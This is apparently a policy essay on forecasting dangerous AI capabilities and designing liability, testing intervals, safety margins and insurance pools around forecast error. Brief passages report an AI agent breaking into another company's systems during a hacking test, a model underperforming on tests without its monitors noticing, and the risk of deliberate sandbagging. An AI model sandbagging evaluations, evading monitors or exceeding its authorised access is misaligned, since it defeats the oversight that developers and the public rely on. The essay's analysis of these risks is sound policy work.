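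Developers should also be responsible for looking hard enough for harmful behaviour in their systems. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that AI's creators are best able to foresee such behaviour but currently have little incentive to investigate it. If a court excused developers for every ability they had not foreseen, the developer that ran the fewest tests would have the best defence.

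Uncertainty about what courts will require can distort behaviour in either direction. Calfee and Craswell consider a company that must pay for all the expected harm if a court finds it liable. Let x be how much risk the company takes, x* the best amount for society, L(x) the expected harm, and F(x) the probability of liability. L′ and F′ show how fast these last two rise as the company takes more risk. At x*, the company's gain from taking slightly more risk is:

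[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

If the result is positive, the company will take too much risk because it may escape liability. A negative result will make the company too cautious, because extra care reduces its chance of having to pay anything.

Suppose the expected harm is $50 million and rises by $2 million with each unit of risk, and the chance of liability is 30%. If the chance of liability rises by 5 percentage points per unit, the formula gives 1.4 − 2.5, or −1.1, so the developer will be too cautious. If courts are so unpredictable that the chance rises by only 2 points, the formula gives 1.4 − 1.0, or 0.4, so the developer will take too much risk. For safety, the greater worry is a standard so vague that better work hardly improves a developer's chances in court.

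Vague standards can also hurt companies. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Baker and Raskolnikov find that greater uncertainty harms firms when regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations. An otherwise sensible policy of investigating the largest misses first might have this effect.

Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a short list of what they expect. It might include repeating small runs, allowing for planned post-training, testing the forecasting method on past models and registering a forecast range before training. Developers would then know what they had to do, and courts would judge fewer technical questions from scratch. Regulators would need to update the list often, or developers would keep following methods that no longer worked.

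### How the law treats other uncertain predictions

US securities law gives companies considerable protection when they make honest predictions. Under a 1995 statute, investors generally cannot win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if investors cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false or misleading. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* adds that the company must be eligible and the statement must not be excluded.

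The U.S. Code's protection for forecasts excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it does not cover the forecasts in Anthropic's filings. A company can instead rely on "bespeaks caution", a doctrine developed by the courts under which sufficient warnings can protect a forecast. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) describes it as an important defence when the statutory protection is unavailable.

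The exclusion may have reduced the number of forecasts instead of improving them. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the law professor Amanda Rose argued that it prevents nearly all public disclosure of management projections in such offerings, which harms reasonable investors. An AI law could avoid this by requiring forecasts, but a company afraid of lawsuits could still make them as vague as the law allowed.

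In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements* explains that the investors who sued did not dispute that the company sincerely held this opinion. The Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Posner (2015) quotes the Court's remark that the law is not an invitation to "Monday morning quarterback" a company's opinions, meaning to criticise them with hindsight.

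But the U.S. Supreme Court also held that a company can be liable for leaving out important facts about how it reached its opinion, if a reasonable investor would have assumed otherwise. Suppose an AI company wrote, "We believe our next model will not reach the threshold." This could be misleading if the company had tested only one small model, or if its own forecasting team disagreed. A regulator could apply the same test to capability forecasts without deciding what the best forecast would have been.

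Evidence law offers a way to judge the forecasting methods themselves. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that federal judges may ask before admitting scientific testimony, including whether anyone has tested the method and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it. Judges may also ask about the method's known or potential error rate, though the Court did not set a maximum.

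Some methods for forecasting base models could do reasonably well under this test, since researchers have measured their errors on models left out of the fit. Forecasts of finished frontier models would do worse, because outsiders have hardly any record from which to calculate an error rate. This would be a problem for both sides in court, since a regulator's expert who testified that a competent developer would have forecast 75 instead of 60 would also need a method with a known error rate.

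The trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, shows how easily people can confuse a bad prediction with a bad assessment of risk. On 31 March that year, after months of small tremors, a government commission of experts met in the city. On 6 April the earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a judge convicted six scientists and engineers and a civil protection official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

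The defendants in the L'Aquila earthquake trial were charged with assessing the risk poorly and giving the public incomplete and falsely reassuring information, which led some residents who usually left their homes after tremors to stay indoors. Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* shows from the written judgment that the judge accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake. Many scientists had wrongly believed that the defendants were punished for failing to predict it. The judge reasoned that if science cannot predict earthquakes, it cannot predict their absence either. Similarly, a developer that cannot forecast a dangerous ability has no basis for promising that its next model will lack it.

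The judge also looked at how each victim had behaved and did not hold the defendants responsible for every death. One elderly woman always slept near her door so that she could get out quickly, but her roof collapsed before she could leave, so better information would not have saved her.

In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and engineers. The commission's main conclusion had been that a major earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out, Eos reports. The court upheld 13 of the 29 manslaughter counts against the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. In an interview recorded before the meeting, he had said that the small tremors were releasing energy and making a large earthquake less likely, a claim most experts reject. The judges found a proven link between a defendant's words and victims' actions only in his case, according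 to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*. Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction in 2015 (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

The courts eventually distinguished a cautious statement from a confident and false one, but the proceedings lasted about five years. Other experts may have learned that it is safer to say nothing. *Trust and professionalism in science* warns that scientists who face harsh penalties for negligence may avoid important work or try too hard to control its results. American forecasters may have less to fear. According to KQED, the policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr. thinks the precedents protecting US meteorologists look strong for scientific forecasting in general.

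### How much accuracy each consequence needs

A duty to report needs the least accuracy, because a false alarm costs little. Suppose that preparing a report costs $100,000 and early notice is worth $2 million if the model crosses the threshold. The duty is worthwhile whenever the chance of crossing is above 5%. A rough forecast is often accurate enough, because it only has to rule out models that are very unlikely to cross.

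Using a forecast to decide whether safety duties apply requires more accuracy, because mistakes in both directions are expensive. If precautions cost $20 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm in a model that crosses the threshold, they are worthwhile when the chance of crossing is above 40%. The forecaster must then distinguish a 20% chance from a 60% chance, which requires a fairly small bias and a reliable estimate of the spread. Current methods can probably do this only when the forecast is well away from the threshold.

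Fining a company for dishonest or careless forecasting requires agreed standards and good records more than accurate forecasts. Even when forecasts are quite inaccurate, it can be clear that a company hid its own test results or ran no relevant tests.

Fining developers for a miss alone requires the most accurate forecasts, because the miss has to serve as proof of carelessness. In the table, only the spread of the careful developers' errors differs from the single-forecast example.

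| Standard deviation of careful developers' errors | Chance that a careful developer misses | Share of fines that fall on careful developers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 11% | 58% |
| 7 points | 8% | 50% |
| 5 points | 2% | 23% |
| 4 points | 0.6% | 7% |

Careful developers' forecast errors would need a standard deviation of about 4 points and no bias for nine out of ten fines to fall on careless developers. The best published methods come close to this accuracy for base models on some benchmarks when they extrapolate from smaller models of the same design. No method has a public record of such accuracy for finished frontier models.

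## Checking more often and assuming the higher capability

A law can work with less accurate forecasts if it requires developers to test a model repeatedly while they build it, because each forecast then only has to be accurate until the next test. It can also require them to prepare for a model more capable than their central estimate. The two requirements work best together, because a developer that tests more often can safely add a smaller margin to its estimate.

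### How error grows with distance

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how far ahead a forecast can reach. They used the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tried to predict how often the most expensive one would solve GSM8K's school maths problems. Their simplest formula resembles the one that Krajewski and colleagues used to relate scores to compute (C), with an added constant, E:

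−log(pass rate) = E + A / C^α

The researchers first fitted the formula to only the models trained with the least compute, then gradually added models trained with more. The forecasts became useful once the data included models with about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With only smaller models, the errors were larger and the values of E, A and α were unreliable. When a model could make 10,000 attempts at each problem and needed only one success, the data had to include models with about a thirtieth of the target's compute. This matters for hacking, where an attacker can also keep trying.

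Getting closer than a hundredth hardly reduced the error, which levelled off at about 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 5%, the forecast would be about 3.7% or 6.7%. Van Adrichem and colleagues used hints to forecast across a thousandfold gap, so a hundredfold gap is not a fixed limit. The models were small, and the forecasting results come from 128 problems on one test.

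For a frontier developer, how far ahead a forecast looks probably matters more than how large an increase in compute it covers. A company planning a new model usually has an earlier one trained with far more than a hundredth of the planned compute. But its training methods may change before the new model is ready, and post-training alone can improve capability as much as a large increase in compute. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports, for example, that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

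### Checkpoints in practice

Under Anthropic's early rule, described in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, the company tested any frontier model that reached four times the compute of the last one tested, even if it was still in training. It also retested its most capable model every three months to account for fine-tuning.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the testing interval in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from three months to six. It explained, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Anthropic's public log of policy changes also records that it had finished its latest tests three days late because staff were improving their elicitation (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* says six months was fine for the time being but would be too long once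 models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up.

Some arithmetic supports this worry. Anthropic counted effective compute, which takes better algorithms into account. Its July 2026 policy illustrates normal progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute per year, which would become 81-fold if progress doubled in speed. Over six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the normal pace and ninefold at the faster one.

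The original policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that tests should give warning while a model had at most a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. With tests every six months, effective compute would grow less than sixfold between tests at the normal pace, but more than sixfold at the faster one. A rule that required a test after each fourfold increase would adjust to the pace, with tests about every seven and a half months at the normal pace and every four months at the faster one.

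The sixfold buffer was itself a capability forecast. Anthropic admits that it did not design its tests in one domain around this buffer, because its techniques did not let it predict one confidently. It relied instead on rough predictions and past observations, and warned that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

Anthropic's current policy relies mainly on a Risk Report published every three to six months, which covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. But checking protects people only if a bad result leads to action. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company's roadmap for improving its security and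 safeguards consists of public goals rather than hard commitments.

Under the EU Code of Practice, developers choose their own trigger points for lighter tests and must justify them. Samwald and colleagues suggest basing the trigger points on time, training compute, stages of development, who has access, computing power per answer, or the tools a model can use. Developers must complete a full risk assessment before release. METR's example framework illustrates a demanding version.

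| Rule | Compute | Calendar | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early practice | 4 times the last tested model | 3 months | None |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | 4 times the last tested model | 6 months of post-training improvements | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed multiple | 3 to 6 months | A much more capable release; a riskier model in internal use |
| METR's example | Every doubling | 6 months for a full assessment | Each post-training phase; new teams, tools or major internal uses |

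If a developer's effective compute grows from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, testing at every fourfold increase gives three tests, while testing at every doubling gives six. Under the formula that Krajewski and colleagues used, with α at 0.2, a score of 40% would rise to about 50% over a fourfold increase and about 45% over a doubling.

### How much to add to the last test

However often a developer tests, its models can improve before the next test. A safety margin allows for this by starting precautions some distance below the threshold. A simple formula for the margin is:

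margin = growth rate × interval + z × error

The growth rate is how fast scores are expected to rise, the interval is the time between tests, and the error is the standard deviation of a forecast over that interval. z sets the confidence level. If errors follow a bell curve, a z of 1.645 gives 95% confidence that the score at the end of the interval will not exceed the last result by more than the margin.

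Suppose a developer's models gain 14 ECI points a year, and a six-month forecast has an error of 4 points. The margin is 14 × 0.5 + 1.645 × 4, or about 14 points, so if the threshold is 170, precautions should begin once a model scores 156. Testing every three months halves the expected growth between tests to 3.5 points. If errors shrink with the square root of time, as they do when each month's error is independent of the last, the forecast error falls to 2.8 points and the margin to about 8.

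| Time between tests | Expected growth | Allowance for error | Margin | Margin if growth is 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14.0 | 9.3 | 23 | 36 |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 6.6 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 4.7 | 8 | 11 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5 |

The last column uses the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic. If a company missed such a change, its margin would be 6 points too small with tests every six months, but only about 1 point too small with monthly tests. Frequent testing therefore protects developers against errors in the assumed growth rate as well as against ordinary scatter.

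Testing more often also shortens the time a developer spends on precautions it does not yet need. At 14 points a year, a developer that tests every six months would start precautions, on average, about nine months before its models reached the threshold. Testing every three months would reduce that average to about five and a half months. If the precautions are expensive, the saving may pay for the extra tests.

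These gains have a limit, because some of the error comes from the test itself and does not shrink when tests are closer together. Suppose the 4-point error combines 3 points of measurement error with about 2.6 points from unpredictable progress (independent errors combine by their squares). The margin for three months is then about 9 points instead of 8, and even constant testing would require a margin of about 5. Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so this minimum may be rising.

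### Precautions unless tests rule out the ability

Under an ordinary safety rule, a developer must take precautions once there is evidence that its model is dangerous. A reversed burden requires precautions unless the developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. SB 1047's margin for safety and the Anthropic policy in force in May 2025 both followed this logic. The Anthropic policy allowed the company to use its ordinary safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger safeguards.

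That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

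OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as High in biology, the second-highest level in its safety policy, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The company had warned in June that its coming models might reach that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The forecast did not need to be precise to be useful, since it gave the company about a month to prepare.

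OpenAI applied the same approach to hacking in December 2025. After the jump from 27% to 76%, it said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in that area.

Ruling out an ability takes many tests. If a model fails a hacking task 20 times in a row and the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 100 straight failures, the upper limit is about 3%. But an attacker who could make 100 attempts with a 3% chance each would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts would probably fail at all of them, the developer would need more than 400 straight failures.

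Some abilities are even harder to rule out because the evidence depends on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The company had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 even though it thought the model was below the threshold. Publishing a report by default takes little effort, and it makes sense when further tests are unlikely to settle the question.

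### OpenAI's Astra

The clearest test of both remedies came in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking, one level above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. The company had received the results over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before.

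Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection of the model's parameters and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also said it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

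On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Since it might have seen some of these flaws in training, the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In separate trials run by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at first restricting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

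By acting on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for confirmation, OpenAI gained 25 days of extra protection. The checkpoint also caught a dangerous ability before the public had access, as intended. But Astra already existed when OpenAI tightened its security, so a thief who had copied it in July would have had much of the same ability. Under its default from December, OpenAI had prepared for models at High, which was one level too low.

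Astra's abilities were only part of the reason for the substantial delay to development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

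In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Nobody could test the delayed model before it was trained, so Anthropic had to base the delay on what it expected the model might do.

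### Which estimate to act on

A developer that assumes the worst imaginable model would never train anything, so it needs a rule for how cautious to be. Let U be the cost of underestimating a model, meaning the net loss if it crosses the threshold without precautions. Let O be the cost of overestimating it, meaning the cost of precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If p is the chance that the model will cross, precautions are worthwhile when:

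p × U > (1 − p) × O

This is the same as acting on a particular point in the forecast's distribution:

forecast quantile = U / (U + O)

If underestimating costs nine times as much as overestimating, the developer should act on the 90th percentile of its forecast, the score it thinks the model has only a 10% chance of exceeding. For example, if precautions cost $20 million and prevent $200 million of harm, underestimating costs $180 million (U) and overestimating costs $20 million (O), so the precautions are worthwhile whenever the chance of crossing the threshold is above 10%.

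Suppose a developer's central forecast is 60 and the threshold is 70. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the 90th percentile is about 66 and the developer can go ahead without the precautions. If it is 10 points, the 90th percentile is about 73 and the precautions apply. A developer can therefore reduce its burden by forecasting more accurately, which gives it a reason to invest in better methods. It can also reduce its burden by overstating its certainty, so a regulator would need to check the forecaster's calibration.

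Using 95% confidence for the safety margin treats underestimating a capability as 19 times as bad as overestimating it. With a ratio of 9 to 1, z would be 1.28 and the six-month margin would be about 12 points instead of 14. Nobody has measured the right ratio for a dangerous AI capability, but if the errors follow a bell curve, even a ratio of 99 to 1 would raise the margin to only about 16 points. Large surprises are probably more common than a bell curve implies, and a very cautious rule depends heavily on how common they are.

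The regulator should set the ratio, because the developer pays for unnecessary precautions while other people would suffer most of the harm if necessary ones were missing. If the true ratio is 9 to 1 but the developer expects to suffer only a ninth of the harm from underestimating, its own ratio is 1 to 1 and it will act on the median. The ratio can also differ between precautions, since cheap ones are worth taking at a smaller chance of danger.

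### The cost of testing

Anthropic's move from testing every three months to every six is evidence that frequent tests can make each test worse. Money is a smaller problem. The British government hacking test mentioned earlier costs $3,000 to $5,000 an attempt. At that price, 100 attempts at each of six checkpoints would cost $1.8 million to $3 million, less than 1% of the cost of a $500 million model. Finding skilled testers is harder, and pausing a training run to wait for them leaves expensive chips idle.

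The best approach is to run quick automated tests often and thorough ones less often, as the EU Code allows. A surprising result on a quick test can trigger a full assessment early. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code also requires developers to define their risk tiers in advance, so they cannot raise their tolerance when a result is inconvenient. Developers should likewise state in advance which quick-test results would lead to a full assessment.

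Precautions can cost more than tests. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their answers. A developer would reasonably object to running such monitoring on every small model, so the size of the margin matters.

### Jumps between checkpoints

A margin based on past growth fails if a model improves suddenly. Suppose the law had set a threshold of 70% on OpenAI's hacking test in August 2025. A score of 27% would have been 43 points short, far outside every margin in the table, but OpenAI released a model that scored above 70% within three months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment of AI sabotage.

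More tests would reduce this problem but not remove it. The two OpenAI models were separate products, and tests after each phase of training between them would probably have shown some of the rise earlier. A law could also set the old margin aside when a developer makes a major change to its training method. For example, if a developer introduced a new kind of reinforcement learning, the precautions would apply by default until it had tested a model trained that way. This would have been useful when reasoning models first appeared, because the size of the gain was hard to predict from past growth.

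Worked solutions may help a developer see a jump in capability coming. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues tried forecasting from compute and from the probability that a model gives to a correct written solution. The formula based on that probability hardly changed even when they fitted it to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, though its forecasts were about as accurate as those from compute. A developer would have to predict the probability before training, but can measure it directly at a checkpoint, even if the model rarely solves a problem unaided.

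### Use inside the company before testing

A model can do harm before its release if staff give it access to the company's systems or let it run experiments. Even a test can be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, though that incident did not involve Astra. A developer therefore cannot wait for the results of a hacking test before deciding to isolate the computers that run it.

Anthropic's 30-day rule leaves a gap because the 30 days start when the company determines that an internal model poses greater risks, which may be after staff have begun using it. Outside checks can take even longer. METR's finding that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold by 15 July 2026 came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November. METR judged the risk of catastrophe from those models to be low, however.

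The remedy is to check a model before internal use as well as before release. Anthropic's Risk Report describes such a review, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's developers had to complete an alignment evaluation before the company could use the model internally. METR's example framework also requires tests before a model gets new tools or reaches new teams. A model may already be writing and running code during training, so developers have to isolate and monitor it by default from the start, rather than wait for a test to show that these basic precautions are needed.

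### Tests that understate ability

Frequent tests are little help if they all miss the same ability. In 2024 some of Anthropic's tests left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company said the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. But an employee who had worked on the policy said in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the tests had significantly understated the models' abilities, though the models were far enough below the thresholds for this not to matter.

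That defence was reasonable in 2024 but would be poor for a model close to a threshold. If tests understate ability by 6 points on average, the six-month margin should rise from 14 points to 20. Developers can estimate the bias by having a separate team test the model with more time and better tools, then comparing its results with those from routine tests.

A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do badly on tests without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to. This weakens the case for trusting a low score, though it isn't evidence that Astra hid its abilities from OpenAI. The company had instructed it to evade monitoring, and in other tests it respected safety restrictions more reliably than its predecessor. The more capable a model is at other tasks, the less its failure on one dangerous task should count as evidence that it lacks that ability.

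### When the default catches every model

If every new model has to meet the strictest requirements, nobody needs to forecast its capabilities. OpenAI came close to this for hacking when it decided to plan as though every new model could reach High capability. The margin formula shows when a legal rule would have the same effect. Suppose the risk tiers are 20 ECI points apart and a developer gains 14 points a year, so each tier takes about 17 months to cross. With a margin of 14 points and tests every six months, the developer would have to take the next tier's precautions early for about half of that time. With a margin of 8 points and tests every three months, it would be about a third.

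If the forecast error were 12 points instead of 4, the six-month margin would be about 27 points. That is wider than the gap between the tiers, so the next tier's precautions would always apply. Most of Apollo Research's methods had similar errors, of 8 to 12 points, on individual benchmarks. The scales differ, but a regulator relying on an outsider's forecast could easily end up requiring the next tier's precautions permanently.

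A company at the frontier may be right to apply precautions that impose little burden to every new model by default. Its new models will usually be at least as capable as its old ones, so once one has crossed a threshold, it is safest to assume the next will too. The company then needs forecasts mainly for the tier above, to estimate how long it has to prepare. OpenAI needed that kind of forecast in early 2026, when its safeguards were designed for High and its next major model turned out to be Critical.

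A default without exceptions would impose unnecessary precautions on developers further behind. A model that its developer expects to score 60 points below a threshold does not need them, even with a margin of 27 points. The law could let such a developer rely on its forecast until the model tested within that margin, and reverse the burden only for models close enough to the threshold that an ordinary error could take them over it.

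## Sharing the cost of forecast errors among developers

A law could make every developer pay into a fund that covers harm from models more capable than expected, instead of fining the developer whose forecast missed. In the earlier example, a careful developer had an 11% chance of paying a $50 million fine. The fund could instead charge that developer about $5.3 million per forecast and a careless developer $15.4 million. This would protect careful developers from a large fine due to bad luck while still giving careless ones a reason to improve.

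Sharing the cost works only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. If five developers split the cost equally, one that became careful would save the pool about $10 million but keep only about $2 million of that, so it would have no reason to spend more than that on better forecasting. The insurer therefore has to judge how careful each developer is, as a court does, but it can inspect a developer's work before anything goes wrong and make good practice a condition of cover.

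### The nuclear model

Most proposals for AI borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, a US law of 1957 that limits what owners of nuclear power plants must pay the public after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how the layers work:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cover | The private insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million per site |
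| Shared cover | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything beyond | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | No fixed amount |

If an accident at a nuclear plant caused $5.25 billion of damage, the plant's insurers would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners across the industry would share the rest, paying $50 million for each reactor. In ordinary years, owners pay only for their own plants' insurance, which cost an average of $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They had $140 million available, so the other owners did not have to contribute.

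Every large reactor owes the same amount to the shared layer (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so the layer does little to reward care. The incentive to be careful comes mostly from inspections. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to check plants. The utilities are also customers and owners of a mutual insurer, which requires them to join an industry body that runs its own inspections. When that body's warnings about one utility went unheeded, it took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive lost their job.

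### Who would pay, and for what

Trout wants to require developers of frontier models to insure against events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them. Developers would be liable regardless of fault, up to a cap, and victims could not sue anyone else. Trout argues that a company's wealth already limits what it can pay, so a cap set well above that wealth would still increase the money available to victims. Without a cap, premiums could be too high for anyone to afford.

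*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes a shared layer of liability for AI. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. In the simplest version, they would pay only once the responsible company had run out of money. Because bankruptcy might interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy the technology, Friedman also considers having them start paying at a fixed sum, at a percentage of the company's capacity to pay, or when a public authority decides they should.

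*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining ordinary insurance, a mutual owned by frontier developers, bonds that pass some of the risk to investors, and government support for the largest losses. *Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also proposes a government-backed scheme, modelled on Price-Anderson.

These schemes pay for harm rather than for missed forecasts, which is the better design. Suppose a developer forecasts that a model will score 65 on a hacking test, but it scores 75 and a criminal uses the model in an attack. A fund that covered only harm from unexpected ability would have to determine whether a model that scored 65 would have been enough for the attack. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) already predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" under nuclear-style insurance, and this question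 would add another.

A policy could avoid that dispute by paying out when a test score crosses an agreed line. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a similar policy for the opposite error, which pays when an AI system performs worse than the insurer and customer had agreed to expect. A policy for dangerous abilities would pay when a model performed better than expected. But the payment might be far from the actual loss, since a model can cross the line without hurting anyone. It would make more sense to spend the money on extra security and testing than to treat it as compensation.

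### Premiums that reward care

Forecasts are more useful for setting premiums than for triggering payments. Suppose a developer forecasts that its model will score 60, and a model scoring 70 or more would cause an average of $200 million of harm without extra precautions. If the developer's forecasts are unbiased and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance of reaching 70 is 16%, and a premium that just covered the expected harm would be about $32 million. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance is 2% and the premium about $5 million, so halving its error would save the developer about $27 million. Because a developer could lower its premium by understating its error, the insurer would have to estimate that error by testing the developer's method on older models.

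Friedman would instead set each company's share with a formula based on factors such as compute, parameter count and revenue from AI. These figures are easy to check, but the formula would favor small developers more than careful ones, since a company that halved its forecasting error would owe as much as before.

It is unclear whether insurers would do the harder work. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory insurance would give them a strong reason to do it, because they would pay for their own mistakes. It points out that American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. But insurance against hacking is a discouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that these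 insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security.

Trout responds that the risks of frontier AI are so large that insurers would have to pool their money, as they do for nuclear liability, and would then have no competitors to undercut them. That is plausible, but a pool without competitors could also overcharge. Trout suggests regulating premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer.

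### The insurance market in 2026

Insurers have mostly been withdrawing from covering AI risks. According to CSIS, state regulators in the US have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. A few specialist insurers sell AI coverage, but with limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

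The leading developers can buy more insurance than that, though not nearly enough. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, which is less than the private insurance for a single nuclear site. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that a company funds itself. A captive helps a company set money aside, but it shares the risk with others only if it buys reinsurance.

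Trout and colleagues think that if insurers share data and agree on standards, they could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 to businesses that use AI agents. The lead author works for a company that sells this kind of insurance, so the date may be optimistic. Trout and colleagues are more cautious about catastrophes caused by frontier models. They expect a developers' mutual covering these to need most of its money from sources other than traditional insurers.

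*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that investors supply some of the money through catastrophe bonds. Investors earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues note that these bonds are expensive, because the full amount must be held in a trust from the start, and that they provide only about 0.5% of cover against hacking. Investors would also still need an estimate of the risk before buying the bonds.

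### When every developer is wrong at once

Insurance is cheapest when customers' losses are unrelated. The earlier formula for the variance of an average error, s² × (r + (1 − r)/n), also applies to the average across n developers. Here s² is the variance of each developer's errors, and r is the correlation between any two developers' errors. The table shows the standard deviation of the average error as a percentage of the standard deviation for a single developer.

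| Correlation between developers | 5 developers | 20 developers | Lowest possible with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 58% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 85% | 84% |

With a correlation of 0.7 between developers' forecast errors, about 70% of the variance comes from surprises that affect all of them, such as a new training method. Pooling cannot reduce that part, so recruiting more members would hardly help. Pooling also cannot remove a bias that all the developers share.

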